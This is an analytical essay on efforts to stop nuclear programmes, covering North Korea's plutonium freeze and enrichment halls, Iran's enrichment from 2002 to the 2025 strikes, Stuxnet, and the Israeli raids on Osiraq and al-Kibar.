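These are upper limits, because North Korea's economy was shrinking by 10–15% a year in the early 1990s and the country might have finished the reactors late or run them badly. Even so, it never completed either reactor, and the freeze achieved far more than any other measure against the programme. A recent estimate puts North Korea's whole arsenal at about 60 warheads in 2026. Without the freeze, it might have reached that number some twenty years earlier.

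The agreement was in trouble almost from the start. Congress disliked paying for the oil, the new reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea complained that the diplomatic and economic benefits were slow to arrive. In 1997 an IAEA official told American auditors that North Korea "has not fully accepted IAEA safeguards".

American intelligence now had to look for secret plants elsewhere. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which believed that North Korea would cheat on any agreement, wrongly identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the plutonium works at Yongbyon. The United States got inspectors into the site in May 1999, in return for 400,000 tons of food aid. The inspectors found neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and the site was unsuitable for either.

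### The enrichment plant and the collapse

North Korea was cheating by developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. It obtained the Pakistani P-2 design from A. Q. Khan in exchange for missiles. American analysts saw scattered purchases during the 1990s and thought the work was still at the research stage. In 2002 they concluded that it had gone much further. In November of that year, the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

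The plant may have been the one at Kangson, near Pyongyang. *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) reproduces a satellite image of it under construction in 2002. Independent researchers first publicly identified it in 2018, though intelligence agencies may have known about it much earlier. If these dates are right, North Korea was building its first large enrichment plant while inspectors at Yongbyon were confirming that the plutonium plant was idle.

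In October 2002 Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang about uranium enrichment. They denied the accusation, then seemed to admit it the next day in ambiguous terms. The Agreed Framework did not name enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out the 1991 declaration, which banned enrichment.

On 14 November 2002 the consortium announced that it would stop the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart Yongbyon, and ten days later it cut the IAEA's seals. It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. By the end of June it had reprocessed the fuel left over from 1994, which gave it enough plutonium for four or five bombs. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

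The United States gave up a working freeze on plutonium when it stopped the oil deliveries to punish work on uranium, and it stopped neither. Supporters of the decision could argue that continued deliveries would have rewarded cheating and that the centrifuge plant would have gone ahead anyway. The second point is probably true. But enriched uranium was still some years off, while the spent reactor fuel was already in storage and North Korea needed only about six months to turn it into bomb material. Removing that fuel in the 1990s would have made the collapse of the freeze much less damaging.

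Later talks brought inspectors back for a time, but North Korea expelled them in 2009, as AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) notes. They have not returned. In 2010, after years of denials, North Korea invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, to Yongbyon and showed him a new hall of centrifuges because it now wanted foreigners to know about them.

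### Construction watched from space

North Korea has kept building since then, and outsiders have followed the work closely. *Keeping up with the Kangs* (Lair, 2026) lists the known enrichment halls with estimates of their capacity. The last column adds them up.

| Enrichment hall | Completed | Cascades | Weapons-grade uranium, kg a year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 24 | 73 | 73 |
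| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 12 | 37 | 110 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 16 | 49 | 159 |
| Yongbyon, third hall | 2022 | 12 | 37 | 196 |
| Kangson annex | 2024 | 12 | 37 | 233 |
| Yongbyon, second plant | June 2026 | 28 | 85 | 318 |
| Yongbyon, latest extension | Not yet known | 12, if it is for centrifuges | 37 | 355 |

At 25 kilograms a bomb, the halls completed by June 2026 could supply about a dozen bombs a year. The figures assume that every hall is full and running, and that each machine does the 4 units of separative work a year that North Korean scientists have claimed. They roughly match North Korea's own account. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, said in June 2026 that capacity for weapons-grade material had "more than doubled" in five years, and Lair's figures show enrichment capacity doubling between 2021 and that month.

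The second Yongbyon plant shows how much warning satellites can give. North Korea began building it in December 2024, according to *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026). By June 2025 the IAEA had noticed that it resembled Kangson. Lewis and Lair estimated from its dimensions that it would hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades. A year later, state media published photographs of Kim walking between the machines. According to *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (The Korea Times, 2026), the IAEA matched these with pictures taken during construction and concluded in a report dated 28 August 2026 that the building could hold up to 28 cascades. The IAEA report also found signs that the Kangson annex had been operating since January.

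In November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported another extension, to the original Yongbyon plant. Work had started in mid-September, and the outside was complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026) notes that a private news service had already reported the work in September. Satellite pictures do not show what the extension is for. Lair thinks it probably houses centrifuges, because images taken before the roof went on show an open floor with no small rooms. But it is an awkward place to put them, and the extension could still be offices or storage.

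Earlier in 2026 Grossi also spoke of a "rapid increase" in operations at the Yongbyon reactor, which produces plutonium, and of more activity at the reprocessing plant, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The response to all this has been verbal. An American diplomat called the new enrichment plant "deeply troubling", and IAEA members passed a resolution of concern in September, which Kim's sister dismissed as "familiar silly talk". North Korea was already under heavy UN sanctions.

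### Intention, leverage and retaliation

Misreading of North Korea's intentions best explains why the programme was not stopped between 1984 and 1991. The CIA knew what the reactor could produce but allowed for a peaceful purpose, and officials accepted North Korea's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in place of inspections. Fear of war cannot explain why nobody checked the IAEA's form, or why Washington asked Moscow to insist only on treaty membership and not on inspections too, since both steps would have taken little effort. Some of the doubt may also have suited policymakers. Froscher quotes a former official of the Reagan and Bush administrations who blamed "an avoidance of reality" among policymakers who could see how hard the problem would be.

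By 1992 the agencies no longer had doubts, but the United States still could not make North Korea give up the programme. It had no protection or trade to withdraw, as it had with South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet Union had real influence in 1985 and used it to get North Korea to sign the treaty. China would not risk causing a neighbour's collapse. Washington could offer things that North Korea wanted, and in return it got inspections in 1992 and the freeze in 1994. It is unknown whether these offers could have got the plants dismantled, because the United States delivered late and North Korea kept a second programme in reserve. Weak leverage better explains why the halt was temporary than why there was no halt before 1992.

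The threat of retaliation mattered most in 1994, when the plant's purpose was no longer in serious doubt and the bombing plan was ready. The threat also made sanctions riskier and left North Korea little to fear if it later broke the agreement. When North Korea did break it, the United States stopped supplying oil, a loss that North Korea could absorb. The evidence from earlier years is less clear. In 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told South Korea and Japan not to consider military measures, but the reason recorded in the papers is that such talk could jeopardise diplomacy.

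The threat of retaliation probably mattered most of the three, because it remained after analysts had settled the question of intention and negotiators had found terms that North Korea would accept. Since 2006 that threat has included nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 President Donald Trump called his friendly relations with Kim "a good thing", given that North Korea had 57 warheads. He added that the United States could not allow Iran to have a nuclear weapon.

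## Iran from 2002 to June 2025: a disputed right and repeated delay

Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it never left the NPT. IAEA inspectors visited its enrichment plant at Natanz and reported their findings for more than twenty years before Israel bombed the plant in June 2025.

### Natanz comes into the open

Iran's nuclear programme began under the shah, with American help. In 1974 American analysts expected him to build weapons if other countries, particularly India, did so. Rumours of weapons work returned in the 1980s and 1990s, but inspectors found no sign of it. In 1992 Iran let them visit every site they chose, and the IAEA reported that everything it had seen was consistent with peaceful use, as Treverton recounts in *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a study for the agency's history centre.

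In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Commercial satellite images published the following March showed two large underground halls for centrifuge cascades under construction.

Iran's agreement with the IAEA at the time required it to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, so keeping the halls secret was not in itself a violation. But in June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had breached the agreement by failing to declare some of its uranium and the places where it had processed and stored it. That October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and the Europeans affirmed its right to a civilian nuclear programme. In November the IAEA listed more breaches, but said it had "no evidence" that the undeclared work was related to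 weapons.

Inspectors had proved that Iran concealed nuclear work, but not why. The IAEA concluded only in December 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort, before the end of 2003, on work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is a comprehensive assessment that the agency's governing board requested after years of poor cooperation from Iran. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the agency concluded that three undeclared locations had belonged to a "structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board that it could not determine whether the material from those sites was still outside safeguards (IAEA, 2025). The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for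 Concern*, sees clear evidence of past violations in the assessment but no evidence of a current secret programme.

### The right to enrich

Iran maintains that the "inalienable right" in Article IV of the NPT includes enrichment. US administrations have answered that the article does not mention enrichment and protects only activities that comply with the treaty's ban on making weapons. In their view, a state that had hidden nuclear material for years was not automatically entitled to the benefit of the doubt.

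The UN Security Council can bind a state to do more than the NPT requires, so it tried to stop Iran's enrichment without settling the dispute over Iran's right to enrich. In mid-2006 it demanded that Iran stop, and in December it imposed sanctions. Iran called the demand illegal and kept enriching.

Other governments also changed their positions. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium within limits, but in the spring of 2025 American negotiators were again demanding that it stop altogether. For most of the period, Natanz was an inspected plant making low-enriched uranium, and many states outside the West regarded enrichment as Iran's right. A government that wanted to bomb the plant would have had to explain why enrichment, which Japan and Brazil also pursued, justified a war.

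### The 2007 estimate

In December 2007 the United States published the main findings of a new intelligence estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007). In its first sentence, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. In 2005 the same agencies had told policymakers, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

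A draft from June 2007 largely repeated the old view. Then new information arrived, and analysts spent months checking whether Iran had planted it. According to Treverton, the final version had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes, partly because the agencies had been so wrong about Iraq in 2002.

A footnote defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded the declared enrichment that Iran had resumed in January 2006. The agencies therefore believed that Iran had stopped designing a bomb but was continuing to learn how to make the material for one, which was the slower task. They still expected Iran to be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. Treverton criticises them for not stating plainly that the supply of material would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb.

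Few people noticed the footnote. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”*, judged that the estimate had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. President George W. Bush found that European, Russian and Chinese interest in further sanctions also faded. The agencies had credited international pressure with the halt, but publishing their estimate reduced that pressure.

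Henry Kissinger suggested another reason for the halt. American troops had just overthrown the governments of two of Iran's neighbours, one of them supposedly over weapons of mass destruction, and Iran may have feared an invasion too. If so, that fear would fade as the United States became bogged down in Iraq.

The central finding has held up well. American intelligence chiefs were still repeating it in 2012, and the IAEA's 2025 conclusion about a programme that ended in the early 2000s is broadly consistent with it. But the agencies had also judged that secret enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003, and there they seem to have missed something important.

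### Fordow

In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it had realised that other countries knew about it.

The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. If these were IR-1s, Iran's basic machine, they would do roughly 3,000 units of separative work a year, while a large power reactor needs more than 100,000. The plant's size made more sense for weapons. In the *Physics Today* model, fewer than 2,000 such machines, fed with reactor-grade uranium, could make enough material for over three bombs a year.

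The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, says that Fordow began as part of the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons programme before 2003. It says the plant was meant to take uranium enriched to less than 5% at Natanz and enrich it to weapons grade, and that Iran kept working on it in secret after the plan formally ended.

Iran again relied on the six-month rule. In 2003 it had accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran went back to the old rule in 2007, but the IAEA did not accept that a state could do this on its own.

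Once exposed, Fordow could no longer serve as a secret plant, but Iran finished it, let inspectors in and began enriching uranium there. This gave Iran a second enrichment site, much better protected than the first.

### Sanctions and the number of centrifuges

The number of centrifuges is a rough measure of whether economic pressure slowed Iran down.

| Date | Sanctions | Centrifuges installed |
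|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | First UN round | A few hundred |
| Early 2008 | Two UN rounds | About 3,000 |
| November 2009 | Three UN rounds | 8,692 |
| Late 2013 | Four UN rounds, plus American and European measures against banks and oil | About 19,000 |
| 2016 to 2018 | Main nuclear sanctions lifted under the deal | About 6,100 |
| June 2025 | American sanctions in force again since 2018 | Over 20,000 |

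The 2009 figure comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), and the last from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The 2025 total understates the growth in enrichment capacity, because by then about two-thirds of the cascades consisted of newer, more powerful machines. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium also grew, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

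Iran kept adding centrifuges under sanctions and removed them only when it had a deal. The sanctions may still have slowed the work, since Iran had limited supplies of some of the special metals that centrifuges need. They also gave the countries negotiating with Iran something to trade. Iran's oil exports had fallen by about half by the time it agreed to an interim freeze in November 2013. On this evidence, sanctions were a poor way to stop construction directly, but the 2015 deal would have been hard to get without them.

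### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that security companies discovered in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm presumably arrived on a removable drive.

Albright and colleagues describe how Stuxnet worked. The IR-1 centrifuge, which Iran copied from Pakistan's P-1, normally spins at up to 1,064 turns a second. Stuxnet sent the motors a command to speed up towards 1,410 over 15 minutes, close to the point at which the aluminium rotor flies apart. It then waited 27 days, slowed the motors for 50 minutes, waited another 27 days and started again. Meanwhile it sent false readings to the operators, who thought the machines were running normally.

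IAEA cameras at the plant's doors recorded the cyberattack's effect. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* reports that workers carried out 900 to 1,000 broken centrifuges, more than a tenth of the total, over about six months in late 2009 and early 2010. The IR-1 centrifuge was already unreliable, with up to 10% failing each year, so Iran lost about as many machines in those six months as it would normally lose in a year. It replaced them almost as fast as it removed them, and production of low-enriched uranium rose over the same winter.

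Estimates of how long the Stuxnet cyberattack delayed Iran differ widely. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, a student journal article. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimates less than three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), and thinks the attack probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) describes the evidence of damage as circumstantial and suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran.

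Much of this disagreement is about what Iran would have achieved without the attack. Output rose but stayed far below the machines' design capacity, and Albright and colleagues think Iran may have missed its targets. In a later report, described in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they called the effect "significant". The low estimates fit the production figures better, though a worm that also made engineers distrust their instruments could have caused delays those figures do not show.

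Stuxnet probably could not have done much more damage without being discovered. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that its designers settled for reducing the plant's efficiency because a catastrophic breakdown would have exposed them. After security companies found the worm, Iran got their analysis and software patches for free.

### Killings and further sabotage

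Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers linked to the nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work before 2003, was shot dead in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel for the killings.

The effect of these deaths on the programme is very hard to measure. The number of centrifuges roughly doubled between 2009 and 2013, when four of the five deaths occurred, but the men were not all centrifuge engineers. Fakhrizadeh's knowledge of weapon design would have mattered only if Iran had decided to build a bomb. The political effect is easier to trace. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and an end to the wider inspections unless other countries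 lifted their sanctions.

Sabotage at Natanz had a similar outcome. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). In April 2021 a blackout hit the enrichment halls. Centrifuges have to slow down gradually and can shake themselves to pieces if the main and backup power fail together, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%.

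### What the 2015 deal stopped

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that took effect in January 2016. For ten years Iran would have no more than 6,104 centrifuges installed, all of them IR-1s, with 5,060 enriching uranium. For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and enrich nothing at Fordow. It shipped most of its existing stock to Russia. In return the other governments lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

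The Obama administration said that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. A simple calculation supports the one-year estimate. Each centrifuge does about one unit of separative work a year, so 5,060 of them would take about a year to do the roughly 5,000 units needed to enrich natural uranium for one bomb. The small permitted stock of enriched uranium would have saved Iran only a little of that work.

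Inspectors could also watch Iran's centrifuge workshops, uranium mills and stored machines, which ordinary safeguards cover less fully. This monitoring made a secret enrichment plant much harder to equip and supply.

Critics objected that the deal's limits would expire. The deal also left Iran able to rebuild its capacity, because the surplus centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring and Iran could reinstall many of them if the agreement failed.

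The 2015 nuclear agreement failed because the United States left it on 8 May 2018. President Donald Trump restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the agreement's limits. Iran waited exactly a year and then abandoned its commitments one at a time. During 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level and restarted enrichment at Fordow. In January 2021 it began enriching uranium to 20%, and on 23 February it stopped carrying out the agreement altogether.

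The loss of monitoring may have mattered as much as the extra uranium. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency could still measure enriched uranium at the declared plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where they all were. In 2025 the agency said it had lost knowledge that it "will not be possible to restore".

### Why 60% is close to 90%

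Enriching uranium to 20% takes nearly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60% takes about 98%. At 60%, only two atoms of uranium-238 remain for every three of uranium-235.

About 44 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is enough to make one bomb's worth, 25 kilograms at 90%, if the leftover uranium is at 20%. This takes around 56 units of separative work, compared with nearly 5,000 when starting from natural uranium. The 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges running at Fordow in May 2025 could have done it in about three weeks, at one unit each per year, and Iran's newer machines would have been faster.

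Iran was also producing the material faster. In December 2024 it began feeding its 60% cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. According to a May 2025 IAEA report, this raised Fordow's output to more than 34 kilograms a month, enough for one bomb about every six weeks if enriched further.

Iran answered the complaints in a written reply to the IAEA, pointing out that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60% and that the agency was monitoring the stock. Its deputy foreign minister said that 493 of the 682 inspections the IAEA had made in 32 states were in Iran, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. He argued that there was "no cause for concern" as long as inspections continued. Iran was right that the treaty sets no upper limit on enrichment. But it had no power reactors that needed uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors could not prevent it from enriching the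 stock further to weapons grade.

### No agreed trigger

At each stage there was a reason for other governments to respond with something less than force.

| Date | What Iran did | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | Built a secret plant and hid nuclear material | It suspended enrichment and accepted wider inspections |
| 2006 | Resumed enrichment | The uranium was at reactor grade, and sanctions had not been tried |
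| 2009 | Admitted building Fordow | The plant was unfinished, and Iran opened it to inspectors |
| 2010 | Enriched to 20% | It needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran |
| 2019 | Exceeded the limits of the 2015 deal | The United States had left the deal first |
| 2021 | Enriched to 60% | Talks on restoring the deal had just begun |
| 2023 | Left particles at 83.7% for inspectors to find | Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and inspectors found no stock at that level |

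Each reason was at least plausible, and none of these steps was much bigger than the one before it. A government that had accepted 20% enrichment would have found it hard to explain why the next increase should mean war. Governments also disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. The United States usually wanted to stop Iran from getting a weapon, while Israel wanted to stop it from gaining the ability to make one quickly.

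Israel did once announce a trigger. In September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN and drew a red line across it, at the point where Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one weapon after further enrichment. Iran kept producing 20% uranium but converted part of it to oxide for reactor fuel, which kept the stock in gas form below the level most analysts thought Netanyahu meant. The line seems to have restrained that stock, but it did not limit the number of centrifuges, and Iran added thousands more over the following year.

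### Did the delay work?

On the favourable reading, delay worked, since Iran still had no bomb nearly 23 years after Natanz was exposed. The 2007 US intelligence estimate attributed to Iran "a cost-benefit approach rather than a rush to a weapon", and its later behaviour fits that description. By about 2012 Iran could probably have expelled the inspectors and made the material for a bomb, but it chose not to. An early attack might have convinced its leaders that they needed a weapon, and might have ended the inspections that kept outsiders informed.

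On the other reading, delay let Iran assemble almost everything it would need for a bomb. In 2003 a state that wanted to stop Iranian enrichment faced an unfinished plant and a small number of unreliable machines. By 2025 it faced three working plants, one of them inside a mountain, run by engineers with almost two decades of practice. The chance that an attack would end the programme, *p* in the earlier model of a single strike, had fallen a long way. Outsiders still did not know whether Iran wanted a bomb, so they had not gained the clear evidence that would have made waiting worthwhile.

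The lack of a bomb is weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems, because it depended partly on a decision that Iran's leaders could reverse at any time. The size of the stockpile doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake from the start either, because between 2016 and 2018 Iran had fewer centrifuges and much less enriched uranium than in 2013, and inspectors could see more of the programme. Outsiders gained most from delay when they used it to bargain. The worst growth in Iran's capacity came after the United States abandoned the deal without an equally effective replacement.

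### June 2025

The United States and Iran were negotiating again in the spring of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that on 17 May Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, almost 50% more than in February. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in nearly twenty years. The same day Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and to install newer centrifuges at Fordow. The IAEA replied that it would inspect the Isfahan site on 13 June.

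Israel attacked that day, before the inspection could take place. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, as Murphy reports in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026).

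## When force was used: Iraq, Syria, and Iran since June 2025

Before it attacked Iran, Israel had destroyed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Neither country rebuilt its reactor. But Iraq responded with a larger programme that outsiders could no longer see, while Syria seems to have given up.

### What the Osiraq reactor could have made

Around the end of 1974 Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused to sell one and instead supplied a 70-megawatt research reactor known as Osiraq or Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said in 1975 that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

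Those who call the raid a success point out that Iraq had no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), argues that it barely delayed Iraq, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. He collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The last column of the table compares them with the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kilograms for one bomb.

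| Estimate made by | Plutonium, kg a year | Years for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 | 1 |
| France | 4 | 2 |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | 2 | 4 |
| CIA, in 1983 | 1 | 8 |

The Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical, estimating that one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Part of the disagreement may be about method. The CIA believed that Iraq could reach 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the reactor core with a layer of uranium, but would struggle to hide this from the French or the IAEA.

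Any method would have been hard to conceal. Making enough plutonium for one bomb meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and the IAEA planned to visit every two to four weeks. Making the plutonium would also have used more fuel than research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries.

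Reiter's argument depends on inspectors noticing and France then acting, and there is some historical reason to doubt both. In 1980, after an Iranian air raid, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying the building was unsafe. The IAEA later missed most of Iraq's secret work. But that work was at undeclared sites with no foreign staff, so the IAEA's failure to detect it is weak evidence that inspectors would have missed 1,200 movements of rods at Osiraq.

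### The programme that replaced it

In September 1981 Saddam put Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, to work on a secret weapons programme. Jafar had been in detention since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The growth in spending is less certain than the growth in staff. If Hymans is right that Iraq's enrichment work cost roughly $1 billion, spending grew to about 2.5 times its original level, rather than 25 times.

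France declined to rebuild the reactor, and Iraq turned mainly to enrichment, which it could do in buildings unknown to inspectors. Iraq also considered leaving the NPT. Jafar advised against this, telling Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osiraq was in ruins while Iraq built elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide sources of heat, and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

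American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion also reported that the loss of the reactor in the raid "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief, she adds that Iraq wanted to use Osiraq to learn skills for a later reactor that nobody would inspect, and never meant to make its bomb plutonium at Osiraq itself.

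Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter is answering, thinks the raid succeeded because enrichment was a slower route and gave Iraq problems it had not solved by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq was making progress. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and could have made 55 kilograms a year by 1997. Reiter also doubts that Iraq could have had a bomb by 1991 even with plutonium from Osiraq, because its scientists had not finished designing one.

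Tamsett and Reiter could both be partly right, because the answer depends on when one judges the raid. In 1991 Iraq may have been further from a bomb than it would have been with its reactor. Without the Gulf War, it would probably have been closer by the late 1990s, with hidden plants and thousands of trained staff. The war ended the programme, but nobody planning the raid in 1981 could have counted on that.

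### Al-Kibar

American officials later said that construction of the reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, began in about 2001. North Korea helped to build it, and the building's plain outer walls hid what was inside from satellites. Israel obtained photographs from inside only in early 2007, when the reactor was within months of being able to run and little time was left to intervene.

Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the air force could destroy it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor. They were much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a reprocessing plant. The United States had invaded Iraq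 four years earlier over weapons that did not exist, and this time it preferred to start with diplomacy.

In terms of the earlier single-strike model, the chance of success, *p*, was close to one. Bush objected because of the consequences of a strike, *C*, and the doubt about Syria's purpose, *q*. Israel had the same evidence but far more to lose, since it shared a border with Syria and had fought several wars with it. The programme also seemed to depend on one building, and the reactor had not yet run, so bombing it would not spread radioactive fission products. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

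Few governments condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA and others from learning more, and denied that there had been a reactor.

Because of that denial, Syria's government never explained why it did not try again. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that a state with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier, which could explain Syria's case. Syria had bought much of its programme from North Korea and would have had to repeat the purchase while inspectors were asking questions. The civil war that began in 2011 then made any large project much harder. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which may have made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate.

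### Sixteen attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Attacks made during a war between states delayed it less, because many missed or the attacker did not know where the important plants were.

Fuhrmann's history of such attacks helps to explain the difference. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and set its production back by a few months. Iranian jets hit Osiraq in September 1980 on their way home from another raid and caused only minor damage. In 1991 American bombs missed many Iraqi nuclear targets, and other sites escaped because the United States did not know about them. In January 1993, after inspectors had been working in Iraq, American cruise missiles hit a known enrichment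 plant and seriously curtailed the remaining enrichment work.

The length of a delay can never be observed directly, because it depends on when the country would have reached the same stage without the attack. That date is always a judgement about engineers, suppliers and political will. Barak's estimate of the delay from one two-minute raid is 15 years, while Reiter's estimate for the same raid is near zero. The sample of 16 is also small, and governments presumably attack when they expect to succeed, so the average result may overstate how well bombing would work against a harder target.

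Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law gives an attacker the weakest case and condemnation is most likely. Bas and Coe's model predicts that governments will wait to attack until a bomb seems imminent. If Kreps and Fuhrmann are right, that is when force has usually worked least well.

They did not expect the earlier successes to carry over to Iran. They pointed out in Good Authority that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, and that Iran had probably learned from this. Braut-Hegghammer was more worried about Iran's response. An attack might lead a state that can already make bomb material to decide to build a bomb, and such a state would need less time to rebuild.

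### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. At Natanz it destroyed the above-ground pilot plant and the electrical supply to the underground halls. Fordow was too deep for Israel's bombs. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen bunker-busting bombs, each weighing more than 13 tonnes, on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Murphy reports that in the 12-day campaign Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

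President Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" the plants. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. No inspector has been inside the bombed plants to check these claims.

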